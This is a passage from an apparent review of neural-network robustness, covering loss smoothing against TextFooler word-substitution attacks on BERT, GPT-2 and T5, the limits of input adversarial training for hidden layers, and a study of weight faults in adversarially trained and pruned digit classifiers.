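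Smoothing the loss across hidden layers can also help. Sun and colleagues added their measure to the training loss of three language models. Accuracy under TextFooler rose from 47.9 to 75.1 per cent for BERT, from 63.9 to 87.8 for GPT-2 and from 53.9 to 89.3 for T5, with no drop on unchanged reviews. The method tends to pick layers whose scores correlate with TextFooler's success, so the comparison somewhat favours the method. But accuracy also rose sharply under a second word-replacement attack. On a harder set of adversarial questions about whether one sentence follows from another, most of the gains were only one or two points.

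There is less evidence that training on inputs protects hidden layers. Kumari and colleagues estimated the sensitivity of their networks near test images. Adversarial training on pixels made the whole network less sensitive, but it did not consistently do the same for the part after a hidden layer. The layers before the hidden layer can make the whole network less sensitive by shrinking perturbations to the input, but they cannot shrink a perturbation that enters after them.

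Adversarial training on inputs may even worsen the effects of some internal disturbances. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026), in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, trained a small network with three convolutional layers to read handwritten digits, with and without adversarial training. They then set a growing share of its weights to zero to imitate faults that leave stored weights stuck at zero. These weight faults disturb the activations only indirectly.

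Without faults, the adversarially trained network classified 91 per cent of images correctly under a strong pixel attack. But its accuracy on clean images began to fall at lower fault rates than the ordinary network's did, and the gap became clear once more than 20 per cent of the weights had failed. Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training moves the decision boundary to where faults easily disturb it, but they didn't test this explanation. They cite earlier work that found a similar weakness in fully connected networks.

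They also expected pruning, which removes the smallest weights to save memory, to make faults more harmful, since each remaining weight matters more, but they saw no consistent effect. With 40 per cent of the remaining weights at zero, average accuracy on clean images was 70 per cent without pruning, 94 per cent after pruning 40 per cent of the weights and 72 per cent after pruning 80 per cent. Each figure averages only five runs, and the standard deviation for the unpruned network was 31 points, so which weights fail seems to matter more than how many the network started with.
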